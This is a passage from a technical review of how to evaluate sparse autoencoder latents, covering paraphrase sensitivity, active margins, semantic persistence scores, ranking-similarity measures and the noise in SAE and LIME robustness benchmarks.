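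An evaluation could therefore sort latents before scoring them, starting with the ratio λ from the geometric account. A latent's score is w · h + b, where w here is its row of W_enc. Setting v = w makes λ(w) the mean squared change in the latent's score when the meaning changes, divided by the mean squared change under paraphrase. A high ratio suggests that the latent follows meaning.

A low ratio could come from a good latent for wording or a bad latent for meaning. An evaluator who sorted latents by behaviour alone would excuse every unreliable latent by reclassifying it as a latent for wording. To avoid this, the evaluator can use the label to predict whether the latent should be active on each paraphrase, and then score the predictions on new texts.

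Suppose a latent's label is "the word 'profit'", and 40 of 100 paraphrases keep that word. If the latent is active on exactly those 40, its feature sensitivity is only 0.40, but its label correctly predicts whether it is active on every paraphrase. A second latent with the same label is active on 40 paraphrases chosen at random. Its sensitivity is also 0.40, but its label is correct only about 52% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). Measuring agreement with the label therefore distinguishes two latents that have the same sensitivity.

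The same caution applies to changes of subject matter. van der Ben and colleagues note that a latent whose label scores differently on Wikipedia than on another corpus may be specific to one domain. But they also found unstable scores between two corpora of general web text, where that explanation is much less plausible. Huang and colleagues leave open whether people would recognise a concept as lost when a latent drops out in their paraphrase tests. Sorting the latents first would help to answer that.

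### The Semantic Persistence Score

Unlike all the checks so far, the Semantic Persistence Score (SPS) of Ertan and colleagues uses an SAE to measure whether meaning was preserved. They were studying copyright, and asked whether a developer could paraphrase data before training to defeat membership inference attacks, which are used to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. They needed an automatic measure of whether the paraphrases kept the meaning.

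They split the original text x and its paraphrase x̃ into K matching spans of prose, s₁ to s_K and s̃₁ to s̃_K. For each span, an SAE on a separate model gives a vector f of latent activations. The score is the average cosine similarity between matching spans:

SPS(x, x̃) = (1/K) Σₖ f(sₖ) · f(s̃ₖ) / (‖f(sₖ)‖ ‖f(s̃ₖ)‖)

Activations are never negative here, so cosine similarity runs from 0, when no latent is active in both versions, to 1, when the activations are proportional. Strong latents dominate the score. Suppose a span activates a latent for its topic at strength 5 and a latent for a particular city at strength 1. If the paraphrase names a different city, the topic latent might stay at 5 while a different city latent activates at 1. The cosine similarity would then be 25/26, or 0.96, even though the paraphrase gets a fact wrong. The top-k overlap with k = 2 would be only 0.5.

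Ertan and colleagues had three language models paraphrase text from five sources. Their pipeline, SAGE, allowed up to three attempts per document to reach a high SPS and a low word overlap, measured as the average of three overlap scores for words and character sequences. It stopped early if SPS reached 0.60 and overlap was at most 0.35, thresholds the researchers call heuristic. A variant, SAGE-R, also removed the documents' structure and replaced facts such as names, numbers and dates with placeholders. The table gives averages over the three language models, with SPS computed using an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2B.

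| Source of text | SPS, SAGE | SPS, SAGE-R | Word overlap, SAGE | Word overlap, SAGE-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.721 | 0.657 | 0.340 | 0.289 |
| Wikipedia | 0.687 | 0.495 | 0.355 | 0.221 |
| Web pages | 0.634 | 0.541 | 0.241 | 0.189 |
| PubMed | 0.729 | 0.610 | 0.310 | 0.260 |
| Hacker News | 0.574 | 0.518 | 0.203 | 0.172 |

SPS was lower for SAGE-R in every case, as it was for the other Gemma-2B layers tested and for SAEs on two other models. The paper takes this consistent order as evidence that SPS measures meaning. But word overlap, which doesn't measure meaning, puts the two versions in the same order for every source and every paraphrasing model, and its correlation with SPS across the ten combinations in the table is about 0.89. The ordering alone is therefore weak evidence that SPS measures meaning, though this doesn't show that SPS measures only wording, since technical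 texts may keep both their terms and their meaning more easily.

The absolute values are even harder to interpret. arXiv abstracts with their facts removed score 0.657, above the 0.60 threshold, while Hacker News comments with their facts intact score only 0.574. The average for SAGE also varies with the SAE, from 0.62 on one layer of GPT-2 Small to 0.73 on one layer of Gemma-2B. Ertan and colleagues conclude that no universal threshold exists and recommend comparing scores only within one model and layer, or averaging over several.

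Alongside SPS, language models graded the answers of models trained on each version of the text. The average grade was 49.5 out of 100 after training on the original text, 52.8 with SAGE and 49.1 with SAGE-R. However, the model scored 47.8 without this training. Since training on the original text added only 1.7 points, the test can't show much about whether a paraphrase preserved that text's content.

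Outside evidence is mixed on whether similar sets of latents mean similar content. Bolik and colleagues grouped 30,000 text snippets by the overlap of their active sets and got recognisable topics, such as political conferences. But when they added a compatible adjective to a noun, typically 20% to 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun became inactive, even though a yellow shovel, for example, is still a shovel. Overlap therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to topic but a poor guide to small differences in meaning.

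SPS is circular in two ways. Ertan and colleagues used it both to choose the paraphrases and to report how good they were, which favours paraphrases that suit that particular SAE. Scoring the paraphrases again with SAEs on other models reduces this problem. The deeper problem is that they justify SPS by saying that individual latents correspond to specific meanings, which is part of what a robustness test should check. This matters less for their study of membership inference than it would for an evaluation of SAEs.

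Suppose an evaluator has 100 genuine paraphrases, and an SAE gives similar vectors for 60 of them. Keeping only pairs with a high SPS would discard the 40 failures and make the SAE appear perfectly stable. If the SAE's vectors also barely changed when a sentence was negated, the filter would keep the negated sentence as a paraphrase and count the similar vectors as a success. Filtering with a second SAE helps only where the two SAEs fail on different pairs. It is safer to decide which pairs preserve meaning before running any SAE on them, and to include pairs with similar wording but opposite meanings.

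## How often a single latent switches on or off

With pairs of texts that mean the same thing, an evaluator can follow one latent and count its flips. The drop rate covers paraphrases of texts that activate the latent, and is the share on which the latent is inactive. The intrusion rate covers paraphrases of texts that don't activate it, and is the share on which it is active. Feature sensitivity is one minus the drop rate. Huang and colleagues write it as

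S_i = E_{x: A_i(x) = 1} P_{x′ ~ Para(x)} [A_i(x′) = 1],

where A_i(x) is 1 if latent i is active on text x and 0 otherwise, and Para(x) is the distribution of paraphrases of x. If a latent is active on 50 texts with three paraphrases each, and on 120 of those 150 paraphrases, its sensitivity is 0.8.

Intrusions are harder to express as a rate, because almost every latent is inactive on any one text. Suppose 20 of a dictionary's 16,384 latents are active on a text, and an edit swaps ten of them for ten others. The ten intrusions make up half of the new active set, but only 0.06% of the latents that had been inactive. Mei and Ma report intrusions as a share of the new active set. After word substitutions, 13% of the originally active latents dropped out and 13% of the new active set were intrusions. After edits that added context or a wrapper, both shares were between 45% and 50%.

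Evaluators also have to decide when a latent counts as active on a whole text. Some count it as active if it activates on any token. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses only the final token. Huang and colleagues average the activation vectors of all the tokens and run the SAE once on the average. The any-token rule makes intrusions more common on long texts. A latent with a 0.1% chance of a false activation per token would have about a 12% chance of at least one in 128 tokens, if activations were independent across tokens.

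Most studies count a latent as active whenever its activation is above zero. Raising this threshold can raise or lower the measured sensitivity. Suppose a latent is strongly active, at about 5, on 60 texts and weakly active, at about 0.1, on 40 more. On one paraphrase of each text, it stays strongly active in 57 of the 60 strong cases and above zero in 20 of the 40 weak ones. Its sensitivity is 77/100, or 0.77, with a threshold of zero, and 57/60, or 0.95, with a threshold of 1, because the higher threshold excludes the weak cases. A threshold of 5 would lower the sensitivity again, because small changes would push many strong cases below it.

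A latent in a JumpReLU SAE is zero unless its input exceeds a built-in threshold θ, so "above zero" is already a demanding standard for these SAEs. In one SAE on Gemma 3 27B, Karne found the median active latent at 1.67 times its threshold and 11.6% of active latents within 10% of theirs. Under TopK the cutoff changes with every text, so a latent with an activation just above zero may be barely inside the top k, or there may be no excluded latent close to it.

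### Why sensitivity is not enough for a monitor

Suppose 100 texts in a collection of 100,000 concern a topic that a monitor should catch. Suppose also that a latent is active on 90% of them and on 0.1% of the rest. If the monitor flags every text that activates the latent, it raises 90 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so 47% of its alerts are correct. Perfect sensitivity would raise that share only to 50%, while halving the false-activation rate would raise it to 64%.

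A small test can't establish a false-activation rate this low. If a latent stays inactive on 300 unrelated texts, its actual rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, the same monitor would produce about 1,000 false activations alongside its 90 true ones.

The example also assumes that the latent is active on 90% of all relevant texts. S_i does not measure this share, because it starts from texts that already activate the latent. In July 2024, Turner, Jermyn and Batson looked for relevant texts that don't activate the latent, and reported the results in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets for relevance to each of four concepts with well-known latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. Too few snippets concerned the Golden Gate Bridge to test that latent. The latents for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions were inactive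 throughout most of the snippets relevant to them. For example, a snippet about molecules that inhibit nerve growth got the top relevance rating, but the brain-science latent was not active on any of its tokens.

Other latents sometimes covered text that the brain-science latent missed. One tended to be active near the word "brain", often where the brain-science latent was inactive. Turner, Jermyn and Batson concluded that one latent's sensitivity doesn't show how well an SAE captures a concept. A monitor might therefore work better with a group of latents, although each extra latent adds its own false activations.

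### Testing latents on newly written texts

Tian and colleagues designed a sensitivity test that doesn't depend on labels, because a wrong label can make a latent seem to fail. For each latent, they searched 2 million tokens of text and collected 15 activating passages: the ten strongest, and five sampled with a preference for strong activations. They cut each passage to the activating token and ten tokens on either side. They gave GPT-4.1-mini the 15 passages, with the activating tokens marked, and had it generate ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these ten that activate it. In early trials, adding automatically written labels to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latents, apparently because some labels were too general.

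The new texts share a theme with the examples but don't paraphrase them. Given passages about expensive watermelons and watermelon sorbet, the language model might write one about a watermelon-eating contest. The method therefore tests whether a latent responds to the whole range of content suggested by its examples, most of which activate it strongly.

Tian and colleagues kept a latent only if it had at least 15 activating passages and at least 90% of the shortened passages still activated it. Their main analysis used an SAE with about a million latents on Gemma 2 2B, and 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled passed both filters.

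The second filter is reasonable because a latent that needs a long context would fail on short texts for lack of context. But it also removes many unreliable latents. Across 112 smaller SAEs, the average sensitivity was 0.830 before this filter and 0.983 after it. The published averages therefore describe latents that a short passage reliably activates, and would be too high for a latent chosen at random.

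Even among the latents that passed, some with high-scoring labels had low sensitivity. Of 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. The correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

To check whether the generated texts were at fault, Tian and colleagues had people rate 62 texts that had failed to activate their latents. The raters called 79% of these "indistinguishable" from the activating passages, against 83% of 24 real activating passages that served as controls. They judged only one of the 62 "unrelated". With so few controls, the 83% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, but the comparison still suggests that the latents, rather than the texts, caused most of the failures. However, eight well-labelled latents had a sensitivity of zero, three of them possibly because the new texts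 began with the target words, which left no context before them.

### How precise a score from ten texts is

If the ten texts are independent and the true sensitivity is p, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/10), which is about 0.09 when p is 0.9 and 0.16 when p is 0.5. The real error may be larger because GPT-4.1-mini wrote all ten texts in one query, so they may resemble each other.

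Chance alone doesn't explain the 82 poor scores. If all 1,347 latents had a true sensitivity of 0.9, only about two would score 0.5 or less. If they all had 0.8, about 44 would, but almost none would score 0.2 or less, whereas the study found 23. Still, a low score for any particular latent could be partly bad luck. Anyone planning to use or reject a specific latent should test it on more texts, since a hundred independent texts would bring the standard error down to 0.05 at most.

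Averages over many latents are much more precise. Tian and colleagues compared 29 JumpReLU SAEs on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 at a width of 65K and 0.85 to 0.87 at 1M. The standard error of each average is at most about 0.02, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the decline. The decline persisted after they adjusted for how often the latents activate, and wider dictionaries also did worse in all seven SAE designs they tested.

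The filter may hide part of this decline. It removed 51% of latents at a width of 65K and 79% at 1M. If the removed latents were less sensitive, as they were in the smaller SAEs, the gap between narrow and wide dictionaries would be larger with every latent included.

Feature absorption is one known cause of poor sensitivity. A dictionary might have a latent for mathematics and a more specific one for algebra. Training rewards the SAE for using few latents, so the general latent may stay inactive on texts about algebra. A wider dictionary has room for more specific latents, which could produce more of these gaps.

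### The active budget and the active margin

Huang and colleagues studied TopK SAEs, mainly on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and people reviewed each one. The researchers called latents "rare" if they were active on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors, and "common" if they were active on at least half.

They first made the dictionary wider and raised the active budget k in proportion, as developers often do. Going from 3,072 latents with k = 32 to 12,288 with k = 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of common latents stayed above 0.95. To separate the effects of width and k, they then trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three budgets, using three random seeds for each.

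| Factor | Settings | Mean sensitivity of rare latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active budget k | 32, 64, 128 | 0.645, 0.591, 0.497 |
| Dictionary width | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575, 0.589, 0.570 |

Sensitivity fell by 14.8 points as k rose, while width made little difference. Reconstruction improved over the same range of k, so a developer who chose k by reconstruction error alone would pick the setting with the least reliable rare latents.

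Huang and colleagues explain the drops with the active margin, which is how far an active latent's score lies above the cutoff for being selected. Write m for the margin on the original text and η for the change in margin that a paraphrase causes. The latent drops out of the top k when m + η falls below zero, so

P(drop) = P(η < −m).

If η followed a standard normal distribution, a latent with a margin of 0.1 would drop on 46% of paraphrases, and one with a margin of 2 on about 2%. The measured drop rate fell steadily from 94.1% in the group nearest the cutoff to 0.6% in the group farthest from it.

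This simple model can't produce a drop rate of 94.1%, because a symmetric η gives at most 50%. One likely reason for the higher rate is regression to the mean. A latent that only just made the top k on one wording was probably helped by that wording. For example, when "BIGBANG is one of those musical entities that transcends language" was paraphrased as "BIGBANG is a musical group that surpasses language barriers", a latent fell from 128th, the last place in the top k, to 155th.

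The groups may also include latents that were never active. Together they contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 text pairs, which suggests that the researchers counted every latent in the top k, including any that the ReLU then set to zero. A second statistic also suggests this. In the same layer, the probability that a randomly chosen latent that dropped had a smaller margin than one that stayed is 0.728, whereas the drop rates in the groups imply about 0.90, so the two figures probably cover different sets of latents. The lower figure is safer to rely on, and it still indicates that margin is a useful predictor. The same statistic was between 0.747 and 0.850 in six other layers.

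The same pattern appeared in a JumpReLU SAE on Gemma 2 9B, where the margin is the distance above the latent's threshold. The drop rate was 61.8% nearest the threshold and 1.5% farthest from it. A monitor can compute the margin without paraphrases, so it could flag latents that are barely active.

### Training latents to keep their rank

Huang and colleagues first tried widening the gap at the cutoff for all texts. This halved the share of texts with a very small gap, but it quadrupled the reconstruction error and lowered the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.585 to 0.428. They then added a narrower penalty to the training loss:

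L_rank = λ · E_{i active on x} [γ − (a_i(x′) − B(x′))]₊

Here a_i(x′) is the latent's score on the paraphrase, and B(x′) is a smoothed average of the scores just below the cutoff. The subscript + replaces negative values with zero, so the penalty applies only when a latent that was active on the original scores less than γ above B(x′) on the paraphrase. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to reconstruction.

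| Model and texts | Rare-latent sensitivity before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, texts used to choose the settings | 0.585 | 0.707 | +12.3 |
| GPT-2, held-out texts | 0.467 | 0.555 | +8.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.929 | 0.946 | +1.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.647 | 0.639 | −0.8 |

For GPT-2, the gain on held-out texts is the fairer estimate because those texts weren't used to choose the method. This gain is large compared with the variation between training seeds, and reconstruction barely changed. On Gemma, the change is about the size of its standard error. Huang and colleagues note that fewer Gemma texts have a small gap at the cutoff, so there are fewer cases the penalty can improve. Yet Gemma's rare latents dropped out on more than a third of paraphrases, so many of these drops must have another cause.

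The choice of texts changed the sensitivity score more than the repair did. The same unrepaired GPT-2 SAEs scored 0.585 on one collection and 0.467 on the other, a gap of 11.8 points, while the repair raised the score by 8.8 points. Absolute sensitivities measured on different collections are therefore not comparable.

Huang and colleagues also took rare latents that were active on a text and tested them on a paraphrase of that text and on a paraphrase of a different text. The repair raised activation from 0.690 to 0.755 on the correct paraphrase and from 0.452 to 0.507 on the mismatched one. The difference between the two, which measures how well the latents track content, grew only from 0.238 to 0.248. Most of the gain in this check therefore came from latents being active more often in general, which raises doubts about what the repair achieved. In the monitoring example above, a change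 like this could easily add more false alerts than true ones.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies reach opposite conclusions about which design choice lowers sensitivity.

| | Tian and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of more active latents | Sensitivity rises slightly | Sensitivity falls by 14.8 points |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Sensitivity falls by about 7 points | Almost none |
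| Activation function | JumpReLU; seven designs in a smaller test | TopK |
| Input to the SAE | Individual tokens | Average over all tokens |
| Starting texts | Mostly the latent's strongest examples | Any text that activates the latent |
| Latents included | At least 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, and active on shortened passages | Active on 0.5% to 5% of vectors |

The activation function, though the most obvious explanation, can't be the only one. Tian and colleagues tested seven designs, including TopK, and found that sensitivity generally rose with the number of active latents, although the results were noisy. In the JumpReLU check by Huang and colleagues, about 24% of active latents dropped out overall, compared with 6% to 15% in the JumpReLU SAEs that Tian and colleagues tested. The test procedure probably accounts for much of that gap, though the models and dictionaries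 also differ.

Averaging over tokens could strongly affect which latents are active. An encoder's scores are a linear function of the activation vector, so a latent's score on the average vector equals the average of its scores on the tokens. Suppose a latent scores 6 on one word in a 20-word text and −0.1 on each of the others. It is active on that word, but its score on the average vector is only about 0.2. It may miss the top k, or be so close to the cutoff that a slightly longer paraphrase removes it. Latents that respond a little to many words are more likely to reach the top k. This may be why latents that are active on at most 5% of vectors were also active on 45% of mismatched paraphrases, because the averaged vectors seem to share a few latents that activate on much of the text.

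The "rare" group also contains different kinds of latents as k changes. In a TopK SAE, the average latent can be active on at most a fraction k/n of inputs, where n is the number of latents. With 12,288 latents and k = 32, the average is at most 0.26%, so latents in the "rare" group are active at least about twice as often as average. With 3,072 latents and k = 128, the average can be as high as 4.2%, and most of the "rare" range lies below it. Part of the decline that Huang and colleagues attribute to k could therefore come from comparing different kinds of latents.

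Their results support this. When they raised width and k together, the average stayed at about 1%, and sensitivity fell by only 6.5 points over the same range of k. If the widest dictionary also scored 0.585 at k = 128 in the factorial, the two narrower ones must have averaged about 0.45 to give the reported mean of 0.497. In those two, the "rare" group has shifted furthest towards latents that are active less often than average.

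None of these latents are rare by the standards of the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries. An average latent in the million-latent SAE is active on about 0.01% of tokens, so the "rare" GPT-2 latents activate roughly 50 to 500 times as often. The sensitivity figures for the widest GPT-2 dictionary exclude about three quarters of the latents that ever activate, because those latents fall below the 0.5% floor.

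The choice of starting texts could explain how both findings about the number of active latents are true. Suppose a latent scores 5 on its strongest examples and 2 on a similar new text. If the cutoff is 2.5 at k = 32 and 1 at k = 128, the latent is active on the new text only at the larger k, so its sensitivity rises. Now suppose a second latent scores 1.1 on an original text and 0.9 on the paraphrase. At k = 32 it is inactive on both and isn't counted, but at k = 128 it is active only on the original, which counts as a drop. A test that starts from strong examples mainly picks up the first effect, while one that starts from every active latent also picks up the second.

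Karne provides evidence that selecting latents has a large effect on the measured drop rate. The selected latents had content labels and were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. They failed to activate on 14.8% of the English paraphrases in an early layer and 7.3% in a late one. Without that selection, the overlap of whole active sets averaged 0.63, which corresponds to a drop rate of about 23% if the sets are the same size. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and accepted 96% of the English ones unchanged.

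The published averages are not enough to settle the disagreement. A direct test would run both procedures on the same SAEs and follow a fixed set of latents and starting texts as k changes. Until then, the most plausible account is that a larger k makes latents that respond strongly to a topic more stable, but also adds weak, unstable latents to the active set. A monitor that relies on a few strong latents could then benefit from a larger k, while an auditor who reads the whole active set would see more latents that depend on the wording.

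### How noisy accepted metrics are

Interpreting small differences in sensitivity between SAEs also requires an estimate of noise, as experience with better-established metrics shows. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE evaluations, by running each evaluation five times on one fixed SAE with different random seeds. If the scores across these runs have a standard deviation of s, two SAEs with a single run each must differ by about 3.93s for the difference to be significant at the 95% level.

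| Metric | Mean score | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts with five latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Predicting activations from labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Removing a spurious cue from a classifier, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Damaging one classifier but not others, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For the last metric, the difference needed is almost as large as the score itself. Chanin also trained four similar variants of one SAE design, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. A metric with low noise can still be invalid. Scores on the two metrics based on deleting latents sometimes got worse as training went on, and on synthetic data the spurious-cue metric ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones.

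The audit did not cover feature sensitivity, but two of its controls would suit it well. In the first, Chanin shuffled the SAE's decoder, which ruins the reconstruction. The text-classification and label scores hardly changed, because they depend only on the encoder. Feature sensitivity does too, so shuffling the decoder would not change it at all. In the second, an SAE with random weights and a typical number of active latents scored 0.694 on predicting activations from labels, against 0.790 for the real SAE. Random latents could also have fairly high sensitivity, since two texts with similar activation vectors will often give similar scores in any direction.

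The formula can also roughly estimate the noise in sensitivity between training runs. On the smaller text collection, the rare-latent scores of the five unrepaired GPT-2 SAEs had a standard deviation of about 0.04. Two SAEs trained with one seed each would therefore have to differ by about 0.15 for the difference to be distinguishable from this noise. Huang and colleagues found an effect of about that size when they raised k from 32 to 128.

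## How stable the list of strongest latents is

Auditors usually look at the ten or twenty strongest latents on a text and form a view from the whole list. This list can change a lot even when each latent on it is fairly reliable. If twenty latents each stay active on 90% of paraphrases and drop out independently, all twenty stay active on only 12%. Evaluators therefore compare whole lists, and their choice of measure can determine whether a dictionary looks stable or fragile.

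### Measures of overlap and order

The simplest measure is top-k overlap, the share of the k strongest latents that two inputs have in common. The Jaccard index divides the number of latents in both lists by the number in either. When the lists have the same length, the Jaccard index is o/(2 − o), where o is the overlap, so it adds no information. But it also works for sets of different sizes, such as the active sets of a JumpReLU SAE. Both measures ignore the latents' order and strength.

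Two older statistics compare the order of the latents in two lists. Spearman's footrule adds up the number of places each latent has moved. Kendall's tau distance counts the pairs of latents that appear in opposite orders in the two lists. Neither gives extra weight to the top of the list, so swapping the first two latents changes either statistic as much as swapping the ninth and tenth. Both also need an extra rule for latents that appear in only one list.

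Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes account of membership and order together. Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020), in *Assessing top-k preferences*, use it to compare search results and define it as a weighted average of the overlap at every depth:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ_{d=1}^{∞} p^{d−1} o_d

Here o_d is the overlap between the first d entries of each list, and p lies between 0 and 1. Clarke and colleagues describe p as the searcher's patience. A small p puts nearly all the weight on the first few ranks, and increasing it spreads the weight further down. For lists of five latents, the terms beyond depth 5 require an assumption about the overlap. A common one is that it stays at o₅, which adds p⁵ · o₅ to the first five terms.

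Suppose the five strongest latents on a text are A, B, C, D and E, in that order, and three rewordings produce the lists BACFG, EDCBA and FABCD.

| Similarity to ABCDE | BACFG | EDCBA | FABCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 overlap | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Jaccard index | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Spearman's footrule | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.67 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
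| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

In the footrule row, a missing latent counts as having moved 2.5 places, half the length of the list. The score is 1 − total/12, where the total is the number of places all the latents moved and 12 is the largest total possible for two orderings of the same five latents. The Kendall row gives the share of pairs that are in the same order in both lists, using only latents that appear in both.

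Each changed list is the most similar to the original under at least one measure. Top-5 overlap ranks EDCBA first and BACFG last. RBO with p = 0.5 reverses that order because BACFG still has A and B in its top two places. At depths 1 to 5, BACFG's overlaps with the original are 0, 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.6, and EDCBA's are 0, 0, 0.33, 0.75 and 1.

Raising p to 0.9 restores the order given by top-5 overlap, but mostly because of the assumption about the rest of the list. Depths beyond 5 account for p⁵ of the weight, which is 3% at p = 0.5 and 59% at p = 0.9. Without the extra term for this assumption, the three scores at p = 0.9 would be 0.27, 0.15 and 0.21, in the same order as at p = 0.5, and two identical lists would score only 0.41. An evaluator with an SAE can largely avoid the assumption by ranking all the active latents instead of five. With 60 active latents and p = 0.9, less than 0.2% of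 the weight lies beyond the end of the list.

RBO also ignores strength, which matters when latents are nearly tied. If the two strongest latents, A and B, have strengths of 5.1 and 5.0, a tiny change can swap them. At p = 0.5, that swap lowers RBO from 1 to 0.5, the same drop as if their strengths were 5.1 and 0.2. A cutoff at rank k has a similar weakness, since a tiny change can replace a latent just inside the cutoff with one just outside, as happens with a thin active margin.

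### One threshold and nine success rates

The studies of LIME's word rankings show how much the choice of similarity measure affects a robustness result. In the 2024 study, Burger and colleagues counted an attack as successful once the similarity between the new ranking and the original fell below a threshold. They used nine similarity measures, four thresholds, and batches of 50 texts. The table gives the success rates at a threshold of 50%. The weighted versions of the measures give more weight to words that mattered more in the original explanation.

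| Measure | Tweets | Symptom descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard, weighted | 0% | 2% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 7% | 8% |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 29% | 20% |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 40% | 24% |
| Spearman, weighted | 43% | 60% |
| "Kendall", weighted | 74% | 72% |
| Spearman | 83% | 92% |
| Jaccard | 88% | 98% |
| "Kendall" | 100% | 100% |

Every row uses the same classifier, explainer and rules for replacing words. Depending on the measure, a researcher could report that LIME resisted every attack on the tweets or that it failed every time. The measure also guided the search for altered texts, so each row describes a different set of them, which makes the choice of measure even more important.

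Much of the variation follows from the arithmetic. For example, RBO with p = 0.5 is at least about 0.69 if the top word stays in first place, however much the other words move, and at most 0.5 if another word replaces it. Because no score falls between those values, thresholds of 50% and 60% both measure little more than whether the top word changed. Consistent with this, the success rate is 40% at both thresholds on the tweets and 24% at both on the symptom descriptions.

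Another reason the weighted Jaccard index depends heavily on the top word is that this word can have far more weight than the others. In an explanation for a description of headaches, "headaches" had a weight of 2.80 and the next five words had weights between 0.21 and 0.30, so the top word held 69% of the six words' total weight. The search also had to keep the most important words in the explanation, so it was unlikely to halve the weighted score.

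The formula behind the "Kendall" rows doesn't measure Kendall's tau. The text describes a count of inverted pairs, but the printed formula counts the positions where the two lists have different words. The 2024 study divides that count by the length of the list. The list FABCD, for example, has no inverted pairs among the shared latents, because A, B, C and D keep their original order. But every position has a different latent from before, so its similarity under the printed formula is 0.

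The near-total success rates are also consistent with a score that counts words in unchanged positions. A random shuffle keeps half of a list's pairs in their original order on average, so it would usually score about 0.5 on a true count of pairs. Yet 95% of attacks on tweets and 100% of those on symptom descriptions got the score below 0.3. On a count of positions, a random shuffle leaves one word in place on average, which gives about 0.09 for an 11-word list. These results are therefore weak evidence of how Kendall's tau itself would behave.

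### The explainer's own noise

Because LIME deletes words at random, two runs on the same text can produce different rankings. In the 2023 study, Burger and colleagues measured this by changing only the number of random samples. Average similarity to the default explanation was 82% for tweets, 84% for symptom descriptions and 71.5% for film reviews. An attack that lowered the similarity to 70% for a film review would barely have exceeded this noise. Partly for that reason, the 2024 study used thresholds of 60% and below.

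The 2023 study also reported how far the top five words moved in explanations of film reviews with and without an attack. For one classifier, they moved an average of 4.9 places when the text stayed the same and 10.4 places after the attack. The share of words remaining in the top five was 83% with unchanged text, 84% after random word replacements, and 75% after the attack. Random replacements therefore had no visible effect on this share beyond the noise. Of the 25% of top words lost after the attack, 17 percentage points would have been lost anyway.

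Searching for the edit that gives the lowest similarity score can make noise look like fragility. Suppose the scores for an unchanged text vary between runs, with a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If a search computes a new explanation for each of 100 edits, the lowest score will typically be near 0.70 even if none of the edits has any effect, assuming the scores are independent and normally distributed. Rerunning the explainer several times on the chosen text would show whether its low score was due to noise.

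Word replacement causes another problem, because the replaced word always disappears from the explanation. In one example, changing "vomit" to "puked" put "puked" in third place, where "vomit" had been. The Jaccard index counts this as one word lost and another gained, though a doctor would read the two explanations the same way. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, give partial credit for such replacements based on how similar the two words' embeddings are. On the tweets at the 50% threshold, partial credit reduced the success rate from 88% to 0% under the Jaccard index and from 83% to 2% under Spearman's footrule, but left it at 40% under RBO with p = 0.5.

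The drop to zero overstates what the correction achieves. The researchers rescored attacks that had already succeeded, and each search had stopped soon after crossing its threshold. At the 60% threshold, successful attacks on tweets ended at an average Jaccard index of 0.55, so a slightly higher score would turn many of them into failures. A new search guided by the corrected measure might have found other edits that succeeded.

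The same correction could help with dictionaries. If a latent labelled "layoffs" drops out of the top k and one labelled "job cuts" replaces it, top-k overlap counts this as a full loss, even though the interpretation has hardly changed. An evaluator could give partial credit based on how similar the two latents' decoder directions are. The evaluator would need to test this scoring on pairs with opposite meanings, since latents that an auditor needs to tell apart could also have similar directions.

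### Floors and ceilings for dictionaries

An SAE's encoder has no random sampling, so running it twice on the same text should give the same latents, apart from tiny numerical differences. The ceiling measured on repeated text is therefore 1, which says nothing about how easily the list changes. A more useful ceiling comes from changes that everyone agrees are trivial, such as an extra space or different punctuation. The floor comes from unrelated texts, which usually share some latents. With both in hand, an evaluator can report

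adjusted score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Suppose 8 of the 20 strongest latents appear on almost every text. Two texts that share only those 8 have an overlap of 0.4. If a paraphrase keeps those 8 and half of the other 12, its overlap with the original is 0.7, which looks fairly stable. With a floor of 0.4 and a ceiling of 1, the adjusted score is 0.5, which matches the fraction of text-specific latents that the paraphrase kept.

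Real dictionaries contain such latents. Gao and colleagues examined the most frequently active latents in SAEs on GPT-2 small. One was active on about 40% of tokens, more often towards the end of the context, and another on about 35%, mostly near the beginning. A third was active on about 30% of tokens and nearly always had a strength of 14.6 to 14.8 on the first token. Two texts read at the same position are likely to share latents like these, whatever their topics.

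Deleting frequently active latents from the dictionary would be the wrong fix if the model uses what they represent. Sun and colleagues removed these latents' directions from a model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned very few frequently active latents, which suggests that they reflect something in the model rather than a quirk of training. Some of them track a token's position, its part of speech, or the first letter of the words the model may predict next.

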